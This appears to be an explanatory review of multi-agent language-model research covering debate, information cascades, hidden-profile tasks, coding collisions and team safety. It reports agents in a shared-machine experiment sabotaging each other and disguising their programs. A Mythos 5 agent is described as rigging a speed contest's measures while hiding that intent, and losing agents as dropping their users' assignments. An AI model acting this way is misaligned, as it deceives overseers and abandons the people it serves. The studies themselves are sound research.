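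How often the agents reported agreeing depended mostly on their instructions. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for agents told to be hostile. A separate model's judgments of the reply text mostly matched these reports, so the tone affected the agents' arguments as well as the agreement they reported. A developer reading such a transcript could easily mistake politeness for a sign that the agents had persuaded each other.

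*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* describes much less stable agents. When GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B debated questions with right answers, they changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, so debate made them less accurate. If debate were neutral, as in the urn model, the two kinds of change would balance.

The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that newer models resist their peers better. Some of Qian's agents presumably began with the same opinion, which left them little to change. Du and colleagues had noticed that agents were also hard to persuade about facts when all copies of the model had first given the same answer.

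### Where debate beats a vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compares debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using ten combinations of three models. Debate did better in six combinations on school mathematics and three on MMLU, but in none on commonsense questions. The largest loss was 12 points, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU. Each run used 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

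Some of debate's gains over voting only recover accuracy lost by adding weaker agents. One GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents scored 88.4% on school mathematics by voting and 92.8% after debate, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%. Debate lets a strong agent in the minority explain its answer, which voting does not, but the developer could have used only the strong agent.

Debate looks more promising on specialized subjects. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist to copies of Qwen, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate among Qwen agents scored 15 points higher than the vote on questions from academic disciplines. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because first answers that the researchers could not read count against the vote. When they excluded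 unreadable answers, the gain on knowledge questions as a whole was only 1.1 points.

The best evidence at equal compute comes from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Pairs of different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, checked whether another model's response contained an error. If a judge had always sided with whichever model was right, the pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone.

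The form of the debate determined how much of this benefit the pairs achieved. When the two models argued for opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their case, and for four of the six pairs the score fell 14 to 45 points below the better model's score alone. When they sought consensus, they improved on the better model only if both were about equally good. Otherwise the better model gave up correct judgments, and the result was close to the average of the two. In a third protocol, each model was asked to add missing evidence and accept the other's good points. With the same number of tokens, this did better than both voting and repeated answers from one model.

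In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues also beat a majority vote on six benchmarks by starting with varied answers and training agents to state and use their confidence. They found that debate helped more on harder datasets, where the first answers varied more. But their method requires extra first answers and training, so it used more compute than the vote.

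## How a group loses what its members know

In most debates, all the agents have the same facts and can read each other's reasons. In other groups, agents may see only what earlier agents chose, or each may hold a fact that no other agent has. Such a group can reach a wrong decision even though its members together know enough to reach the right one.

### When agents choose in turn

Suppose agents in the discount-code job take turns posting whether the shop stores prices in dollars or cents. Each has read a different file, and each file is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The agents see the earlier posts but not the files those posts were based on. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out what happens in such a sequence if everyone makes the best use of the information they have. The calculation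 below assumes that an agent flips a coin when the evidence is balanced.

The right answer is cents. The first agent posts whatever its file indicates. The second does the same if its file agrees with the first post, and otherwise flips a coin, because the post and the file cancel out. The first two posts can then turn out in three ways:

- Both say cents: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%
- Both say dollars: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%
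- They differ: 21%

Two matching posts are 59.5 / 19.5, or about 3.05, times as likely to be right as wrong. A file that contradicts them shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, so the third agent repeats the posts even if its file contradicts them. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third post and repeats the same answer for the same reason. If the first two posts differ, they cancel out and the third agent relies on its own file, as the first did.

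This is an *information cascade*, which *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines as a situation in which an agent's action does not depend on its private information. A cascade can spread either a right or a wrong answer. Here the herd is wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%, however many agents join. If 11 agents post without seeing each other's posts, their majority answer is wrong about 8% of the time.

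Each follower still acts sensibly, since joining the herd makes it right 75% of the time instead of 70%, but the group loses the contents of every later file. A thousand identical posts justify no more confidence than the two that started the herd, so an agent that can query the shop's live database should trust the database. It will trust the herd instead if it mistakes the posts for a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

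How agents break ties also affects the error rate. If they follow their own file instead of flipping a coin when the evidence is balanced, each post reveals its author's file until one answer leads by two. The herd is then wrong 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of the time.

### Whether models herd

People in experiments of this kind follow their own information more often than they should, according to a 2010 meta-analysis by Weizsäcker that *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports an extreme case of this in language models. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, using private signals that were right 70% of the time. In one version the price stayed at 50, so a trader should have followed the others once buys and sells differed by two or more. This was the case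 in about a third of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

In another version, where the price moved slightly with each trade, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for finance professionals in an earlier study. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone. The prompt asked for a decision under each possible signal, which may have encouraged the models to give a different answer for each. Ignoring other traders reduced the models' profit somewhat, but it also meant that their trades kept revealing their signals.

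*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimated how much weight models give to other people's choices. Nine models played a lawyer, a doctor or an investment analyst. They received one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, and were told how accurate each source was. A weight of 1 means a model used a source exactly as probability theory prescribes.

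| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on advisers | Followed own evidence when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

Models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal task. The paper interprets this as a shift toward following the crowd under high uncertainty. But the effect is small, since a weight of 1.55 makes an adviser who is right 55% of the time count like one who is right 58% of the time. Each accuracy level also appeared in only one task, so the legal setting could be responsible instead of the uncertainty. The models also did not have to work out whether an adviser had merely followed the others, because the prompt gave every adviser's accuracy "in the absence of other information".

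Models followed the crowd much more when they chose songs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing earlier recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how often earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

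Seeing the counts changed which songs became popular, and parallel groups of the same model ended up with different favorites. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Human groups had tended to correct themselves, and in 15 of 16 groups the later choices were closer to those of people who saw no counts. The models showed no such consistent trend.

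Hashemi and colleagues conclude that models are generally more prone to herding than people, but the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. The averages also include small models such as Gemma 3 4B, while GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was sorted. Agents could open only four songs, which contributed to the herding because an agent can't recommend a song it never opened. The effect was smaller when agents could open 12.

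The trading and song experiments probably had different results because of the private information available to the models. A signal with a stated accuracy lets a model calculate what the asset is worth, but a list of titles gives it little reason to prefer one song to another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a similar contrast, citing another study in which models copied analysts' ratings placed in their context. Models may also copy choices that worked badly. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents repeatedly guessed locations on a grid and copied others 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The agents' copying was more weakly linked to payoff than that of any other kind of player in the study.

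The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* proposes a practical test for cascades in tasks with a right answer. A cascade is present if earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. The paper reports more than 99.9% agreement among large models and attributes it to cascades. But copies of one model might agree almost as often without seeing each other's decisions, so only a matched control could show that the earlier positions had any influence.

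### Public answers that hide private ones

Agents in an information cascade really believe the herd's answer is more likely, so a secret ballot would not recover what they know. An experimenter would have to ask what was in their files. A secret ballot would have helped in YS's policy discussions. When YS asked the agents in private what they truly thought, they stated the objection their prompts had given them, but most then made neutral or supportive statements in public.

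The discussion also led agents to underestimate how many members privately objected. YS asked three of the models for estimates afterward. The true figure was 80%, but GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66% and GPT-4o's was 49%. YS reports an average of 42% for Kimi-K2.7 but also reports that only 0.1% of its agents gave an estimate below 50%, and these two figures can't both be right.

One open dissenter rarely changed this. YS added a message from an agent who had serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. With GPT-4o, open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of discussions. With each of the other seven models, this happened in at most 26% of discussions, and with Kimi-K2.7 it never happened.

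Stronger evidence of hidden opposition did not always help. When the dissenter mentioned having spoken to several people with the same concerns, GPT-4o's figure rose to 64%. When the dissenter cited an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy, the figure fell to 25%. Agents may have discounted the poll because they could not check it. The scoring relied only on keywords, so it may also have missed some opposition.

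### Facts that only one agent has

Agents that are willing to speak can still fail to mention the facts that matter. In a *hidden profile* task, the facts that all members share favor a wrong choice, while facts known to only one member each reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) traces the task to a 1985 study by the psychologists Stasser and Titus.

Suppose three agents have to recommend one of two job candidates, Ana or Ben. All three know the same three strengths of Ben's and the same one of Ana's. Each agent also knows one strength of Ana's that the other two don't. If every strength counts equally, each agent sees three for Ben and two for Ana, so all three vote for Ben. Together, they know four strengths of Ana's, which makes her the better candidate. More voters with the same kind of information would not help, because each would also prefer Ben.

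Talking does not easily solve the problem. If one agent mentions its extra fact, the other two see three strengths on each side, so they still have no reason to choose Ana. Shared facts also come up more often because more agents can mention them. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, but all three of Ana's less-known strengths come up in fewer than 3% of discussions. Human groups also spend much more time on shared facts than on facts only one member knows, according to a 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience*.

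Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such choices about hiring, investments and property. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. One coin flip per group would have been right half the time, so for most models the misleading shared facts usually prevailed.

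### Where the facts get lost

A group can miss the right answer because its members don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) separated these explanations with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

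In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks worse, with a school that lacks privacy and a mudslide on the walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Each fact means little by itself, so the agent that knows it may not realize it is worth mentioning.

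Li and colleagues then made agents disclose everything they knew in their first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them. The improvement might be smaller on other tasks, though, because Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without forced disclosure.

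GPT-4.1 groups were more accurate when each agent had to contribute specific facts than when the prompt only told agents to share. On three tasks, groups were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion, and five more rounds did not help. Accuracy was 36.7% when the prompt warned agents that others might have different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. On the 18 tasks, groups reached 80.0% when each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

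Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, there were only five tasks for each group size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

These rates do not show how often groups fail in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that its agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed before any discussion. The important result is that discussion often left the initial mistake in place. Human groups also fell short on the three tasks they tried, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

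### When the group knows who the expert is

Groups can also fail to use knowledge even after they learn who has it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, a team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent had information from the official expert ranking. In other tasks, teams of different models answered questions from academic benchmarks.

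On the benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. These losses are relative, so a team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% has a loss of 25%. In the yacht task, telling the team who the expert was helped only a little, even with a prompt written to make the others defer. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than recognizing it.

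The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too much. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item first and the other three agents rank it ninth. Averaging their rankings puts the item seventh, six places too low. With seven non-experts instead of three, the average is eighth. Pappu and colleagues also found that larger teams did worse.

In HiddenBench, by contrast, agents used each other's facts well once they had them. One likely reason is that an agent can check for itself that a flooded bridge rules out a route, but has to take an expert's ranking partly on trust. The models also differed, as the ranking tasks used only GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

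Compromise leads a team to give an expert too little weight, but it also limits a saboteur's influence. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one member to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered.

### Why more skepticism does not solve both problems

Anthropic tested how well agents cope with an unreliable peer. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might lie. The listener could still identify the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said.

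As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. More skepticism would have helped the weaker listeners. They could, for example, have acted only on reports that a second scout confirmed. That would have removed most of the lies, but also true reports about things only one scout had seen.

In a hidden profile, the same rule removes the facts that the group needs. Nobody can confirm Ana's three extra strengths, because only one agent knows about each. If the agents ignore unconfirmed facts, they see three strengths for Ben and one for Ana, which makes the wrong choice look even better. Trusting every unconfirmed report would help Ana, but it would also let the lying scout deceive the listener. This is why Anthropic argues that making agents more skeptical of everything would fix the problem with the scout but make hidden profiles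 worse.

When agents' reports differ, how much the difference counts against a claim depends on whether the other agents were in a position to know. If two scouts watched the same road and report different speeds, at least one of them is wrong. But when only one agent has called a candidate's former employer, the other agents' silence is not evidence against what it heard. To tell these cases apart, agents need to know where each claim came from and who else could have seen the same thing, which a bare vote or a short summary leaves out.

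General instructions to disagree don't make this distinction, so they can raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to be adversarial, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups, which had shared their facts well without a dissenter, fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

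## Agents that collide over shared work

Agents that have all the facts can still interfere with each other's work. Agents that build something together have to make many separate actions fit, whereas a group choosing a job candidate only has to agree on one answer. The builders need to keep track of what the others have changed, divide the work so that nothing is left out, time their actions well and have a way to settle conflicts.

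### What agents need from each other

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of an agent working from an outdated picture of the code. Two agents start from the same service, which reads prices from a database. One adds a cache, a store of recently read prices, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever the function changes that price. The other agent can't see this work and adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each agent's patch, or set of code changes, works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100, because the bulk update didn't clear the old price from the cache.

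Xia and colleagues looked for such failures using tests that pass with each patch alone but fail with both. They had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a package for building websites, and found only one such failure in 834 runs. They then built tasks in which a scripted change altered a Django function that the agent's code had to call. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs.

Neither rate measures how often agents collide in ordinary work. The real changes had already passed human review, and the researchers had excluded pairs whose edits conflicted. The constructed tasks made a clash almost certain. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 82% of the constructed runs. However, the message described finished work, and agents working at the same time often have only plans to share.

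Some failures start with the division of labor. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without parallel subagents. In one run, Kimi Code's main agent assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a test client to five subagents but left the core module unassigned.

Agents can also leave work undone when it falls between their assignments. In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a main agent rebuilt the software that runs Lua programs. It wrote the core itself and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. The group's version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, 69 of them because of this missing access.

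Kimi Code misjudged its deadline when it had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and, assuming they had two hours, waited for all of them to finish. By the deadline, two subagents had reported back and five others had written code, but the main agent was still waiting. It never checked the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

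Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs that used parallel subagents and found coordination failures in 650. A third of the 804 failures they recorded involved shared files or merging, most often one agent overwriting another's work. Another 29% involved timing and supervision, and 28% the division of tasks. Only 2% involved work that no agent owned, while in 19% the main agent started so many subagents that they exhausted the budget. A longer time limit might have prevented some of these failures.

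Conflicts arise even when agents take turns. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for the same code. In some runs, the second agent started from the first one's finished work. When the requests required changes to the same lines, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. After an overwrite, the tests for the first request passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the second agent kept the first one's work.

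Showing agents which agent had made each edit doubled the rate of overwriting across all tasks, from 15% to 30% of handoffs. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, judged them to be mistakes and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the earlier code as existing behavior and extended it.

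### Searching together and building together

Two experiments by Anthropic suggest how much the task matters. In one, 45 agents with the same instructions, each on its own virtual machine, searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

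The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but its main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look rather than coordination. Roughly half of its flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search, and within those directories Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. A fairer control would give independent agents the same freedom. Still, the result shows that agents can work side by side when they need little from each other. If one misses a flaw, the others' findings are still valid.

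In a much more demanding task, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent again had its own machine and access to a forum, and all of them contributed to one codebase. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of teams, such as programming, art direction and play testing, and in others made one agent chief executive to assign the work. The arrangement made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people.

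The five models worked together in different ways. To add code to the main version, an agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal that someone has to merge. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests that got merged fell steeply as groups grew.

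Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests but rarely edited each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, the average share of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged pull requests and a fairly high code-sharing score.

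Anthropic treats the low scores as a sign that agents avoided working together. But programmers also give files separate owners to prevent conflicts, so a low score could reflect good planning. Neither measure captures whether the files fit together. Sonnet 5's games were also poor. The experiment didn't test a single agent building the game alone, so it can't show whether groups did worse than one agent would have.

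### Two agents compared with one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task had two features that could coexist but usually required changes to overlapping code. Two agents each built one feature in a separate copy of the code and could message each other. A program then merged their work and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

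In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also brought its own feature, part of this decline would occur without any conflict, because more features would have to succeed. If each feature succeeded independently 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in 69% of runs with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured decline is steeper, as expected if the features interfere, because the number of pairs that can conflict rises from one with two agents to six with four.

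Mediratta and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models and varied what the agents knew. In their *contradictory* tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash in the same code, although a joint solution exists. In their *complementary* tasks, the two halves must use the same interface, such as what a function returns. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

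| Who did the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of other models and software showed the same pattern. On average, one agent succeeded on 60% of contradictory tasks, and two unaware agents succeeded on 19%.

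A single agent has an unfair advantage over two unaware ones because it knows both requests. When both parallel agents also knew both requests (last row), they did almost as well, though on contradictory tasks they used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single agent. For Opus 4.8, most of the loss therefore came from the agents not knowing each other's requests. Giving each unaware agent the tests for its own request did not solve this. These agents satisfied both requests in 38% of contradictory tasks, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests.

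Messaging helped surprisingly little, even though the agents could have used it to tell each other their requests. One reason is that they often read messages too late or not at all. About a third of the messages were never read, and the recipient read only 21% to 23% before it started editing. Late reading can't be the whole explanation, because messaging also didn't significantly improve success in CooperBench, where each message automatically appeared in the recipient's context at its next step.

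Messages reduced merge conflicts in CooperBench. When an agent began by sending a plan, conflicts occurred in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. But the agents mostly agreed on where each would edit and often did not settle what the code should do. Agreeing on who edits which file would not have prevented the checkout error in the discount-code job.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a question unanswered. An agent can't easily check a promise when its partner is working in a separate copy of the code, which may be why clear messages did not always help.

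Agents can coordinate well in other settings. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents beat earlier methods for playing with unfamiliar partners in two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In the card game Hanabi, they trailed specialized methods on some measures but scored up to 21.93 with copies of themselves, above the 17.5 that earlier language-model systems reached. Players in these games know the rules and share one goal. That fits the results of Mediratta and colleagues, whose agents did much better once they knew what their partner was trying to do.

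### When everyone has to choose at once

Agents that know the goal and the rules can still block each other if they act at the same moment. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. This is a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits for something that another one holds. Two coding agents can deadlock in the same way if each locks one file and waits for the file the other has locked.

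When agents chose at the same time and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%. Randomness helps because agents deadlock only when their choices match, and copies of one model tend to choose alike.

These deadlock rates are imprecise because each model was tested in only 20 to 30 episodes. They also exaggerate the harm, because even a brief standoff counts as a deadlock, and an agent can end one by putting down its fork. Groups running GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 ate about 0.45 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for the random agents and 0.15 for Gemini's groups.

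Taking turns eliminated deadlocks for GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random agents. Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of episodes, mainly because its agents kept choosing to wait until time ran out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini and simultaneous choice but changed other conditions. One round of messages before each action hardly helped, and agents still deadlocked in 87% of episodes. With three rounds, they never deadlocked in 20 episodes. One round may be too few because agents that all announce the same plan must then all change it at once, without knowing who will give way. Deadlocks also disappeared without any messages when a rule made even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first.

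They conclude that the rules of interaction determine whether agents coordinate, regardless of the model's capability. The Gemini results show that the rules can be decisive. But the five models ranged from 25% to 90% under identical rules, so the choice of model probably matters too.

Doubling the group to ten agents reduced Gemini's deadlock rate to 10%, the opposite of what happened in CooperBench. An agent in the circle competes only with its two neighbors, and a deadlock occurs only if every agent holds exactly one fork. In shared code, by contrast, each new feature can conflict with all the others.

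### When the instructions contradict each other

The experiments so far always had some joint solution, but Anthropic also tested a case that had none. It instructed three agents running the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could control, and none of them initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

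Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked each other out of the shared machine, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. Otherwise it remained unsettled.

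Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Most conflicts among agents running Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models ended within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before undoing the damage and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not by itself make agents cooperative and can let them take forceful action sooner.

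The instructions clearly caused part of this. One agent could succeed only if the other two failed, so even highly skilled agents could not have satisfied all three users. A person who gave all three instructions to one agent would expect it to point out the contradiction and ask which language to use. Anthropic did not report a control like this, which would show whether the models recognize the contradiction when it appears in a single context.

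The instructions don't explain the sabotage, though. No user had asked for it, and each agent could have stopped and reported the conflict. The setup was the same for every model, yet outcomes ranged from mostly force or stalemate with some models to almost always a truce with others. It seems fair to blame the instructions for the conflict and the models for how they handled it. The people running the system share responsibility, since they gave three agents full control of one machine and no one to appeal to.

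Agents can settle a conflict peacefully and still serve their users poorly. In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be choosing the measure for that purpose. The losers accepted the result and dropped their assignments, although their users had never agreed to the contest.

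### Which tasks are likely to cause trouble

The best sign that a task is safe to divide is that each part can be finished and tested without the others. Lyu and colleagues compared single agents with groups on two sets of programming tasks. NL2Repo tests each module separately, and after five minutes the groups passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for single agents. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so working parts earn no credit until an agent connects them, and the groups had no early lead. By the end, the groups were only slightly ahead on both sets.

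Shared work also goes better when the boundaries between parts are clear before it starts. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared a single agent with a managed group whose members shared one copy of the code. On Commit0-Lite, where the files and their dependencies are given, the group scored 56.1% and the single agent 53.1%. On PaperBench, where the manager had to work out a plan from a research paper, the group scored 55.5% and the single agent 57.2%. Agents with separate copies did better than the single agent on both benchmarks.

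Agents tend to do worse on small tasks when they split the work. On SWE-bench Verified, which mostly asks for short repairs to existing code, enabling parallel subagents lowered the success rate from 83% to 59% for Claude Code and from 77% to 59% for Kimi Code, while Codex stayed at 71%. On LoopsBench, the set with the largest tasks in Li and colleagues' study, all three products passed more tests with subagents, by an average of 4.3 points. The sets differ in more than task size, but a small repair offers little work to share, and an agent still has to divide that work and combine the results.

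Adding agents does not help when each step depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft planning task, where every kind of group did worse than a single agent. It also does not help when several agents need the same file, machine or queue and nothing determines which goes first. In the discount-code job, one agent could research the tax rules while another looked up the price format, with little risk of a collision. Assigning the function and the checkout page to different agents is riskier, because neither agent can finish until both know what the function returns.

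## Neglected checks and misconduct that spreads in groups

In the discount-code job, the function agent tests its function and the page agent tests its page. Unless someone also places a trial order, nobody notices that a $40 order costs the customer $5. Either agent could place one, but each may leave it to the other.

When several people could deal with a problem, each is less likely to do so. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies is the best-known work on it. For language models, the question is whether an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team.

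When agents decide independently whether to check, a group does worse than a lone agent only if each member checks much less often than the lone agent would. If a lone agent checks in 90% of runs, eight agents match it when each checks in 25% of runs, because 1 − 0.75⁸ is about 90%. If each checks in 10%, at least one checks in only 57% of runs. But copies of one model tend to decide alike, and if they all treat the check as outside their job, having eight of them doesn't help. Someone also has to act on what a check finds.

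### Teams that build less safe programs

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams with single agents running the same Claude model. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14. Any program that stays within budget therefore misses at least half of the cases.

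A second task is to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, where misinformation attracts the most views. The safety goal again conflicts with the business goal.

The single agent writes the whole program. In the team, a project manager divides the program into eight modules and gives each to a different programmer, and the programmers can't message each other. The table shows how many percentage points worse the team's programs were on safety, based on about 30 runs per model and arrangement.

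| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

Because the goals conflict, a team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less. The lower score could reflect a deliberate choice to save money or a failure to notice the missed patients. To find out which, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and label whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it.

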